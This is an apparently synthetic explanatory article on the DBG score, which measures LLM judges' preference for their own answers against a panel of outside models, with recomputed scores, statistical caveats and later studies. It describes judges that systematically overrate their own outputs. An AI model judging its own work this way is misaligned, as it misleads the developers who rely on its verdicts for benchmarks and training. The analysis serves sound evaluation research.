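# The DBG score: measuring LLM judges' self-preference against gold judgments

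## How the DBG score is defined and how gold judgments are made

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and automatic rules, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists several uses for them: scoring models for benchmarks, supplying the training signal in reward modelling, criticising and rewriting their own drafts in self-refinement, and checking answers against written principles in constitutional AI. In many of these settings, the same model writes and judges the answers.

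Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour an answer more than its quality justifies because the judge wrote it. A benchmark with a self-preferring judge would rank that judge's own model too high, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn the judge's habits as well as its standards. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model is both author and judge, without implying awareness.

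Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that favors its own answers may simply have written better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the DBG score in *Beyond the Surface* to address this problem. The score compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of a panel of outside models on the same answers.

### The trouble with self-vote rates

A judge's self-vote rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer over a rival's. A high rate alone doesn't prove that the judge is biased toward its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that beats a much weaker rival every time can vote for itself every time and be right.

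Panickssery and colleagues used a measure closely related to this rate, the average probability that a model assigns to its own news summary when comparing it with another. They tried two ways to rule out summary quality as the explanation for high scores. Their April 2024 preprint reasoned that if two models compared each other's summaries without bias, their scores should add up to 1, because any probability not assigned to one summary goes to the other. The scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 added up to more than 1 in each pairing, which is evidence that at least one model in each pair was biased toward its own summaries but doesn't show which. For the conference version, Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human comparisons. People chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. These preferences were much weaker than the models' own,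 especially GPT-4's.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes in their measure of self-preference bias. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The bias score is the difference, 0.520. They also give a version that ignores quality, on which GPT-4 scores 0.749, and warn against reading that score as a sign of unfair judging.

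The same data show how much of a high self-vote rate can be deserved. The counts that Wataoka and colleagues report imply that GPT-4 voted for itself in 89.9% of 2,238 comparisons and that people preferred it in 87.6%, an excess of 2.3 percentage points. This is much smaller than 0.520 because it spreads the net surplus of self-votes over all 2,238 comparisons, whereas the 0.520 figure gives full weight to the 278 that GPT-4 lost with human voters.

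### The formula and its assumptions

The DBG score is a subtraction of the second kind. Chen and colleagues derive it from a simple model of judging, in which the score S that a judge gives an answer r is the answer's true quality Q plus the judge's bias b towards it:

S(r) = Q(r) + b(r)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard treatment of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability of choosing the first answer:

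P(first answer wins) = σ(S(first) − S(second)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ equals 0.5 when the scores are level and approaches 1 as the first pulls ahead. Chen and colleagues then assume that the judge has a bias only towards its own answer and none towards the rival's. Write δ for the true quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Averaging the difference over all prompts, written E, gives the score:

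DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. The score is the judge's self-vote rate minus its gold win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the outside panel prefers the judge's answer. Chen and colleagues interpret a score above zero as self-preference and a larger score as more severe self-preference.

A second assumption links the score to the bias itself. When b is small, the difference inside the brackets is roughly b times the slope of σ at δ. If the bias is also only weakly related to the quality gap, the average splits into two factors:

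DBG ≈ E[σ′(δ)] · E[b]

The score is then the average bias multiplied by a factor that depends on how evenly matched the two models are. With a bias of b = 0.5 and equally good answers (δ = 0), the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of about 12 points. If its answers are clearly better (δ = 2), the same bias raises the probability from 88.1% to 92.4%, a score of about 4 points. If they are clearly worse (δ = −2), the score is about 6 points. Scores from different pairs are therefore not directly comparable, and a judge that scores 4 points against a weaker model may be as biased as one that scores 12 points against an equal.

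The assumption that bias is only weakly related to the quality gap may not hold. A model with a false belief may state it in an answer and then, as judge, mark that answer correct because of the same belief. Its apparent bias would then be largest where its answers are worst. Roytburg and colleagues raise the related concern that a judge's skill at a task affects its verdicts on that task. Later tests address this with control responses, which replace the judge's own answers with another model's. The formula also has no term for random judging errors, and this omission matters most for weak judges.

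Nobody can observe σ(δ), so Chen and colleagues replace it with the average verdict of a panel of three outside models, each with some bias towards the judge's answer. The third assumption is that these biases are small or scatter around zero, which would bring the average close to σ(δ). Otherwise, by the same approximation, the score reflects the judge's bias minus the panel's average bias.

Roytburg and colleagues restate the score as self-preference minus accuracy, which equals how often the judge wrongly chooses its own answer minus how often it wrongly rejects it. Wataoka and colleagues' counts for GPT-4 illustrate this, with human votes in place of a panel. GPT-4 chose its own answer when people preferred the other in 160 comparisons (7.1%), and rejected its own answer when people preferred it in 108 (4.8%), a difference of 2.3 points. A score near zero can therefore come from an accurate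 judge or from a poor one whose two kinds of error balance.

### From raw answers to a score

Chen and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion) and gemma-2 (9 billion). A base model has only been through pre-training, while a post-trained model has had further training to follow instructions and has "Instruct" or "it" in its name. The gold panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues chose them from outside the tested families so that no panel member would grade a model from its own family.

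The prompts came from three datasets, 500 drawn at random from each. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and WMT19 contains German text to translate into English. The instructions for the first two set a limit of 200 words, to reduce the advantage that long answers tend to have with LLM judges.

For each prompt, two models wrote an answer and each then judged the pair:

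1. The judge saw both answers under the labels A and B, with no hint of who wrote them, and had to reply with one letter. Base models first saw two worked examples.
2. Chen and colleagues recorded the probabilities the judge gave to the two letters, then swapped the answers and repeated the question, since many judges lean towards a particular position.
3. They averaged each answer's probability over both orders and counted the likelier answer as the winner.
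4. The panel members judged the same pair. Some of them provide no probabilities, so each vote counted as 1 or 0, and the majority gave the gold judgment.
5. The judge's self-vote rate minus its gold win rate is its DBG score.

Step 3 counts winners, whereas the formula averages probabilities. Suppose the rival's answer is slightly better on every prompt (δ = −0.3) and the judge again has a bias of 0.5. The judge's average probability of choosing itself rises from 43% to 55%, so the formula gives 12 points. Counting winners gives 100, because the bias changes the winner of every comparison. With δ = 2 on every prompt, counting gives 0 but the formula gives 4. Under the paper's model, the score as computed is therefore the share of prompts on which the rival's answer is better by less than the bias b.

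In an appendix, Chen and colleagues argue that the shortcut is a good approximation when the judge's probabilities are near 0 or 1. But bias affects close comparisons most, and these are common. When the researchers tried three proprietary models as judges, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 46% to 56% of AlpacaEval prompts.

The paper illustrates the score by comparing Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval. As judges, Qwen picks its own answers 52.3% of the time and Llama picks its own 50.0% of the time. The panel prefers Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%. Computed from these win rates, Qwen's score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2, and Llama's is 50.0 − 45.5 = +4.5. Llama therefore has the higher score, although Qwen picks its own answers more often. Qwen's negative score does not prove that it underrates its own answers, because 2.2 points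 is only about eleven prompts in 500, and if judge and panel differed on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points.

The two scores sum to 2.3, regardless of how the panel votes. Any points the panel adds to one model's gold win rate are subtracted from the other's, so a pair's scores always add up to the sum of the two self-vote rates minus 100. Panickssery and colleagues had used this same excess over 100 as evidence without human data. The panel determines only how the excess is divided between the two models, so any claim about one judge depends on the panel's accuracy.

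### How well the panel matches people

Chen and colleagues checked the panel against human annotators, who compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts from three pairs of models.

| First model | Second model | First model's gold win rate | First model's human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 49.5% | 51.0% |
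| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 42.5% | 40.0% |

The win rates differ by at most 3 points, but people and the panel agree on only 74% of individual items. Chen and colleagues reported that figure for the first pair alone in their June 2025 preprint. The conference version adds the other two pairs but repeats the 74%, so the figure may still describe only the first pair.

Both results can be true because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in a win rate. This supports using the panel, since the DBG score uses only win rates. But with 100 prompts and 26% disagreement, the gap between a human and a gold win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. A check of this size cannot rule out a panel bias of several points, which is as large as either score in the Qwen and Llama example.

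The panel members agree with one another more often than the panel agrees with people. Across four pairs of models, any two members gave the same verdict on 81% to 87% of items. The panel matched people on only 74%. If three equally good judges made independent errors and agreed pairwise 84% of the time, each would be right about 91% of the time and their majority about 98%. The human verdicts would then have to be wrong about a quarter of the time to produce the 74% match. That could be true on questions of helpfulness, where people often differ, or the panel members could be making the same mistakes.

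*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a second human check, which looked at the items that produce a positive score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged its own news summaries against GPT-3.5's, and a different panel (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) compared the same summaries. People reviewed 283 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 80.2% of them. They agreed with 90.5% of the decisions where judge and panel both chose GPT-3.5's summary, and 84.7% where both chose the judge's. They agreed with only 43.8% where the judge preferred its own summary and the panel did not.

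In that last group, the apparent cases of self-preference, the panel did no better than chance. The group is small (the printed percentages imply between 30 and 60 decisions), and some drop is expected because items on which two judges differ tend to be close. Even so, people would also have given much of the credit that the panel recorded as unearned. Barzdukas and colleagues still consider their panel a reasonable proxy overall, but concede that it does poorly on the ambiguous cases that matter most for self-preference.

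Work from 2026 supports the suspicion that judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLM judges from seven families, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on items with known answers. Some items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and others tested pairwise preferences. On both kinds, the judges' errors overlapped so much that nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. On the sentence task, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. By Kohli's formula, three judges with the average correlation found on the preference test would be worth about 1.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5.

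Contreras (June 2026) argues in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that pooling judges, checking their agreement and reversing the order of answers reduce variation among judges but not the biases they share. In the study, three LLM judges and 151 people rated the behaviour of 25 models. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The true difference is probably smaller, because the human ratings were noisy, and correcting for their reported reliability would raise .44 to about .79. Kohli's results are firmer evidence that voting can fail to remove a panel's errors.

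### What panel errors do to a score

The panel's taste can distort the score, and the effect depends on whether the judge shares that taste. Suppose the panel and the judge both overrate a certain style, such as neat formatting, and the judge writes in it. The judge's self-vote rate and gold win rate both rise, and the subtraction removes the shared part, so a judge that overrates its own answers can score near zero. If only the panel overrates the style, only the gold win rate rises, which makes the judge's score too low and its rival's too high by the same amount. In the Qwen and Llama pair, the human check suggests that the panel slightly underrates Qwen's answers, since people liked them 2.5 points more than the panel did. Correcting the full results for this would move Qwen from −2.2 to −4.7 and Llama from +4.5 to +7.0, but the uncertainty is larger than the shift itself.

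Random panel error pulls every gold win rate towards 50%. If the panel's majority verdict is wrong on one item in ten regardless of author, a model that should win 80% of comparisons gets a gold win rate of 74%. Its DBG score rises by 6 points even though its judging hasn't changed, and the weaker model's score falls by 6. The effect vanishes when the two models are equally good. A majority vote reduces this kind of error much more when panel members err independently than when they make the same mistakes.

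## Scores for models of different size, training and reasoning ability

Chen and colleagues report that larger models show less self-preference than smaller ones, that post-training does not increase it, and that reasoning models also show it. The paper's text includes only a few scores, but the figures in the conference version show the win rates for every pair of models. Subtracting the gold win rates from the self-vote rates gives 90 scores, 30 on each of the three datasets. Together, these scores support the paper's conclusions less firmly than its chosen examples do, mainly because a judge's ordinary mistakes can raise its score.

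### Larger and smaller models

To test the effect of size, Chen and colleagues paired large models with smaller ones from the same family. The table gives the scores computed from their win rates (B stands for billion parameters).

| Dataset | Larger and smaller model | Smaller model's gold win rate | Larger model's score | Smaller model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1, 70B and 8B | 27.9% | +0.4 | +21.6 |
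| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, 72B and 7B | 46.1% | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-Instruct, 70B and 8B | 29.8% | +0.7 | +9.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B and 7B | 30.6% | +0.3 | +10.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1, 70B and 8B | 25.8% | +5.2 | +24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, 72B and 7B | 28.9% | +7.7 | +6.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-Instruct, 70B and 8B | 32.0% | +5.5 | +12.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B and 7B | 35.4% | +10.6 | +12.2 |
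| WMT19 | Llama-3.1, 70B and 8B | 26.3% | +5.2 | +8.5 |
| WMT19 | Qwen2.5, 72B and 7B | 25.4% | −1.1 | +14.4 |
| WMT19 | Llama-3.1-Instruct, 70B and 8B | 24.7% | −3.1 | +16.6 |
| WMT19 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B and 7B | 25.5% | +3.2 | +9.5 |

The larger model's score is closer to zero in 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception is base Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, where the two scores differ by only 1.4 points.

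Chen and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, each against the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG score was 41.7 for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges and suggest that larger models score lower because they follow instructions better and assess quality more accurately. But if accuracy is the reason, the trend may have little to do with self-preference.

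### How random errors raise a score

Consider a judge with no self-preference. It agrees with the gold judgment with probability q, whoever wrote the answers, and its own answers have a gold win rate of w. It picks its own answer when it agrees with the panel about an answer that won, or disagrees about one that lost:

self-vote rate = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)

Subtracting w gives its DBG score:

DBG = (1 − q)(1 − 2w)

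This is zero only if the judge never disagrees with the panel or the two models are equally good. Otherwise the weaker model gets a positive score and the stronger model a negative one. The formula is a special case of one in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which shows that error-prone judges overstate low success rates and understate high ones. Their version allows a judge to make one kind of error more often than the other, as a self-preferring judge would by wrongly accepting its own answers more often than it wrongly rejects them.

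Llama-3.1-8B has a gold win rate of 27.9% against the 70B model on AlpacaEval. It scores +21.6, close to the +22.1 it would score if it judged by tossing a coin (q = 0.5). On TruthfulQA, its gold win rate ranges from 25.3% to 44.7% across four rivals, but its self-vote rate stays between 47.4% and 51.8%, so its verdicts hardly follow the quality of the answers. Coin-tossing doesn't fully explain its scores, because against gemma-2-9b on AlpacaEval it scores +14.9, when a coin would give +4.3.

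Much smaller error rates can also produce sizeable scores. On AlpacaEval, random disagreement with the panel on 24.5% of prompts would produce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score of +9.9, and random disagreement on 26% would produce Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's +10.1. People disagreed with the panel about as often in the human check.

The Qwen series fits the same explanation. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the released data and calculated the average probability that each model gave to its own answer when the panel had preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. It was 49.8% for the 0.5B model, 41.4% at 3B, 35.8% at 7B, 24.9% at 14B and 22.3% at 32B. The smallest model was in effect guessing, and the larger models' judgments agreed more with the panel's. The larger models' answers were also better, with gold win rates of 60.2% at 32B and 54.5% at 72B. Both changes would make the small models' positive scores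 disappear at larger sizes even if self-preference stayed the same.

### Scores that random errors cannot explain

The larger model in every size comparison has a gold win rate above 50%, so random judging errors should push its score below zero. Yet ten of the twelve scores are positive, and all four on TruthfulQA are above 5. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the highest score, +10.6, and a gold win rate of 64.6%. If it disagreed with the panel at random on 20% of prompts, it would score −5.8, about 16 points below its actual score.

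Self-preference could explain them, but the judge could also favour some quality that its own answers have and the panel doesn't favour. Errors by the panel could also explain them, because they pull gold win rates towards 50%. Even a flawless judge would score +10.6 here if the panel were wrong at random on 21% of prompts. A steady preference for its own answers is hard to reconcile with the same judge's other TruthfulQA scores, which are +0.3 against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and −5.1 against its own base model.

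Evenly matched pairs give clearer evidence, because random errors by the judge or the panel barely affect the score when w is close to 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it are one such pair. On AlpacaEval, the panel prefers Llama's answers 48.6% of the time, and Llama scores +12.4 and gemma +14.6. On TruthfulQA, the panel prefers Llama's answers 51.8% of the time, and the scores are +22.6 and +8.6. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are also closely matched on both datasets, and all four of their scores lie between +6.1 and +15.6. The panel's preferences can raise one model's score only by lowering the other's by the same amount, so at least one judge in each pair must favour its own answers by more than random error can explain. The judge may do so because it wrote those answers or because it prefers features they tend to have, and the DBG score cannot distinguish these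 two causes.

Scores average higher on TruthfulQA (+6.6) than on AlpacaEval (+4.4) or WMT19 (+4.2). The panel's verdicts cancel within each pair, so they don't affect these averages. TruthfulQA is also the dataset where the misconception that made a judge's answer wrong is most likely to affect its verdict.

The evenly matched pairs offer some support for the claim about size. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are fairly close on AlpacaEval and score only +4.5 and −2.2, well below the smaller post-trained models. But a small model may score higher without being more biased if it is worse at detecting differences in quality. Let δ be the true quality advantage of a judge's own answer, k the fraction of δ that the judge detects, and b its bias, so that it picks its own answer whenever kδ + b is above zero. With b = 0.5, a judge that detects all of δ still picks its own answer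 when that answer is worse by up to 0.5. A judge that detects a quarter of δ does so when its answer is worse by up to 2, so the same bias changes many more of its verdicts.

Later work suggests that self-preference instead increases with model size. Roytburg and colleagues find this increase when they use control responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinicians' questions and rank the unlabelled answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, and in three of the four model families the stronger model did so by the larger margin.

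### Base and post-trained models

Chen and colleagues support their claim about post-training with Llama-3.1-8B, which scores +25.6 as a base model and +0.2 after post-training when the two versions judge each other's answers. The table adds the other four pairs and the other two datasets, with scores again computed from the paper's win rates. Each cell gives the base model's score and then the post-trained model's.

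| Model | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | WMT19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.6, +0.2 | +22.1, −1.3 | +6.7, +8.2 |
| gemma-2-9b | +17.0, +7.4 | +8.4, +8.0 | +14.1, −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.2, +5.4 | +13.4, +5.3 | +6.9, +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.7, −4.4 | −3.3, −0.2 | +4.9, −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −12.8, −11.2 | −25.5, −5.1 | −2.4, +1.1 |

The post-trained model has the lower score in 8 of the 15 comparisons, about what chance would give. On AlpacaEval, it scores lower for Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b and higher for the other three. These results are consistent with the paper's claim that post-training does not generally increase self-preference, but Llama-3.1-8B is an extreme case and not representative of the others.

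Random errors also affect these comparisons. The panel prefers the post-trained model's answers in all 15, so errors raise the base model's score and lower the post-trained model's. Llama-3.1-8B has a gold win rate of 18.2% against its post-trained version, so random disagreement with the panel on 40% of prompts would produce its whole score of +25.6.

Base and post-trained models also judged under different conditions, since only the base models saw worked examples first. When Chen and colleagues repeated six of the post-trained models' AlpacaEval tests with examples, the self-vote rates changed by 0.8 to 4.0 points. The largest change would lower Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's DBG score from +0.2 to −3.8. That hardly affects the contrast with +25.6, but many other differences between models are 4 points or less.

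### Negative scores

The paper's summary says that both base and post-trained models show self-preference, but does not mention that 25 of the 90 scores are negative. Qwen models have 17 negative scores out of 36, gemma models 5 out of 12, and Llama models 3 out of 42, so the sign of a score depends heavily on the model family. The panel may account for part of this difference. In the 12 pairs that set a Llama model against a Qwen model of similar size, Llama has the higher score 11 times, which is what would happen if the panel underrated Llama's answers or overrated Qwen's.

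Random errors can explain some of the negative scores. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores −11.2 against its base model on AlpacaEval, where its gold win rate is 81.5%, and random disagreement with the gold judgments on 18% of prompts would produce that score. Random errors alone would not explain the base model's score of −12.8. Its gold win rate is 18.5%, so they should have raised its self-vote rate, but it picked its own answers only 5.7% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the base model picked its own answers 18.8% of the time and the panel picked them 44.3% of the time. The resulting score of −25.5 is nearly as large in magnitude as the positive score in the paper's main example.

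Panel errors cannot explain the AlpacaEval result either, because the two Qwen scores would add up to −24.0 whatever verdicts the panel gave. Base Qwen2.5-72B may strongly prefer the polished answers that post-training produces, which it seldom writes itself. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, negative scores, like positive ones, can reflect a preference for a style.

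Negative results are also common among newer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal. Each judge's score was how often it picked its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it picked another model's answer in both orders. The score was clearly negative for nine models and clearly positive for eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points. The researchers found no clear link between a model's answer quality and its bias.

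Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores have opposite signs in the two studies. Its four DBG scores on AlpacaEval range from +0.2 to +12.4, while Yang and colleagues give it −6.0. Their measure counts a choice only if the judge makes it again when the answers are swapped, and this model picked its own answer in both orders in just 2.0% of pairs. The DBG score also counts narrow preferences that swapping the answers would reverse.

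### Reasoning models and sampling error

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, alongside the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. All three derive from the same base model, so they have the same size and pre-training. Chen and colleagues compared each with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, and removed the reasoning so that judges saw only the final answers.

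| Judge | Gold win rate | Self-vote rate | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.2% | 62.8% | +2.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | +0.6 |

The paper's text attributes the score of 2.6 to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but its table lists that score for the 32B model. Chen and colleagues cautiously conclude that self-preference is not necessarily weaker in reasoning models, and the data cannot support a more specific claim.

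On each prompt, the judge's verdict on its own answer minus the panel's is +1, 0 or −1, and the DBG score is the average of these differences. If the judge and panel disagree on 20% of prompts, the variance is about 0.2. With 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2/500), or the 2 points mentioned earlier, and the 95% margin is about ±4 points. For the gap between two independent scores, the margin is about ±5.5 points. The largest gap in the table is 4.2 points, so the three models can't be reliably ranked. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score is barely distinguishable from zero; the others are not distinguishable from it.

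Two features of the test make the comparison even harder. QwQ-32B could not have scored above 7.6, because the panel preferred its answers 92.4% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a close relative of panel member DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 favours answers in that style, it raises the distilled model's gold win rate and lowers its DBG score, which then understates the model's self-preference.

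Among the newer reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored +12.4 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored about −10. The Qwen version without extended reasoning scored +9.0, a difference within sampling error. The DeepSeek and Kimi judges did little better than chance at picking the better answer even when the quality gap was large, and the researchers treat bias scores for such judges as practically meaningless.

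### Proprietary models

Chen and colleagues also tested Claude-3.5-Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval. They had no access to these models' output probabilities, so they could not average them over the two presentation orders. Instead, they counted a comparison as a tie if the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. This happened in 46.4% of comparisons for Claude-3.5-Haiku and more often for the other two.

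Excluding ties, Claude-3.5-Haiku picked its own answers 96.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this with a gold win rate of 88.0% and suggest that the model may have self-preference, though they say a more accurate result would need its output probabilities. The 88.0% covers all 500 prompts, while the 96.6% covers only those on which the model gave a consistent verdict. These are probably the prompts where one answer was clearly better, usually Claude-3.5-Haiku's.

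A fair comparison requires the gold win rate on the untied prompts alone, which the paper does not give. If the panel preferred Claude-3.5-Haiku's answers on 78% of the tied prompts, its rate on the untied ones would be 96.6% and the gap would disappear. If each tie counted as half a vote, Claude-3.5-Haiku's self-vote rate would be 75.0% and its score would change from positive to −13.0.

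## Experiments that changed response style and training data

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to find out what produces positive DBG scores. In one, another model rewrote both answers in the same style. In the other, two judges trained on the same data. Most scores moved towards zero in both experiments, but much of the movement came from changes in the panel's verdicts, not the judges'. The researchers also measured how much attention judges pay to their own answers, and used AlpacaEval prompts throughout.

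### Rewriting both answers in one style

The style experiment used four pairs of models, each a larger and a smaller model from the same family. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers, once in an "attractive" style and once in a "humorous" one, and the two models judged the rewritten answers. Chen and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel because it had rewritten the answers, which left GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The table gives the scores computed from the win rates in the conference version.

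| Judge | Original | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +3.3 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 | +7.2 | +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.8 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | +2.0 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +8.6 | +8.3 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | +2.0 | +5.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.4 | +5.7 | +5.9 |

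After rewriting, 14 of the 16 scores are closer to zero than the originals. The exceptions are the two 72B Qwen models in the attractive style. Chen and colleagues conclude that a shared style helps reduce self-preference, and that the content of the answers may explain the rest. However, only three of the 16 changes exceed the margin of about 5.5 points for a difference between two scores. These are both of Llama-3.1-8B's changes and Qwen2.5-7B's change in the attractive style.

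Dropping DeepSeek-V3 from the panel changed some scores about as much as rewriting the answers did. On the same original answers, Llama-3.1-70B scores 0.4 with the full panel and 3.3 with two members. In all four pairs, the larger model's gold win rate was 0.6 to 2.9 points lower with the smaller panel. The two remaining members, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, can also split their vote. They disagreed on 15% to 19% of items in the paper's agreement check, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they counted split votes.

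### Why the scores fell

The table separates each score into its two parts to show what the rewriting changed. It covers the four smaller models, which had the highest original scores. Each cell gives the original, attractive and humorous figures in that order.

| Judge | Self-vote rate (%) | Gold win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5, 49.8, 48.6 | 30.8, 42.6, 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5, 46.8, 47.5 | 46.7, 50.3, 46.2 |
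| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7, 50.8, 52.7 | 31.1, 42.5, 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.7, 46.4, 49.5 | 32.3, 40.7, 43.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers about half the time in all three versions. Its score fell because the panel came to prefer its answers more often. With these gold win rates, a judge choosing at random would have scored 19.2, 7.4 and 8.8, and the model scored 18.7, 7.2 and 7.4. A change in self-preference is therefore not needed to explain the largest drop in the experiment, which the paper uses as an example of the benefit of rewriting.

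The two small post-trained models voted for themselves more often after the rewriting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's self-vote rate rose by 11.1 points in the attractive style and 13.0 in the humorous one, but its gold win rate rose by 11.4 and 14.0, so its score fell only slightly, from 8.6 to 8.3 and 7.6. If random errors had produced the original score, the same error rate would have given only 3.4 and 2.2 after rewriting. Even choosing at random would have given only 7.5 and 4.9. The excess in the actual scores is within sampling error, but this judge could still favour something in its answers that survived the change of style.

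The best evidence for an effect of style comes from the base Qwen models in the humorous version. The panel's verdict on that pair barely changed, but both judges picked their own answers less often, and their scores fell from 4.1 to 1.0 and from 4.8 to 1.3. The sum of the two scores, which does not depend on the panel, fell by 6.6 points. If the judges disagreed on a quarter of the prompts, the 95% margin for this drop would be about 6 points. This is one result out of eight, so it is suggestive at most.

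The same sum fell in seven of the eight comparisons, so the two judges in a pair usually came closer to agreement. That would also happen without any self-preference. When a small model makes more random errors than a large one, the sum of their scores shrinks as their answers become more equal.

The panel may have found the answers more equal because they were closer in quality. DeepSeek-V3 is a much stronger writer than an 8B base model, and it could have fixed the wording or even the facts when it rewrote a clumsy answer. Alternatively, the panel may have been rewarding style from the start. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown, including both Gemini models. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown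 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. This shows that a judge, including a panel member, can prefer a style even when it wrote neither answer.

### Whether the rewriting preserved meaning

The experiment isolates the effect of style only if the rewriting changed nothing else. To check this, Chen and colleagues converted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's original and rewritten answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then plotted both sets with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat map. The two sets of points overlapped heavily, and the researchers took this as evidence that the meaning had changed very little.

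The plot can rule out a wholesale change of subject, but little else. Two clouds of points can overlap even if individual answers have moved far within them, so the distance between each answer and its own rewrite would have been a better measure. Even that distance could miss changes that matter to a judge, such as a corrected date or a missing caveat, because the answer would still be about the same topic and would probably have a similar embedding. The check also covered only one model, which was a strong one, while the answers most likely to need repair came from the small models, whose gold win rates rose the most.

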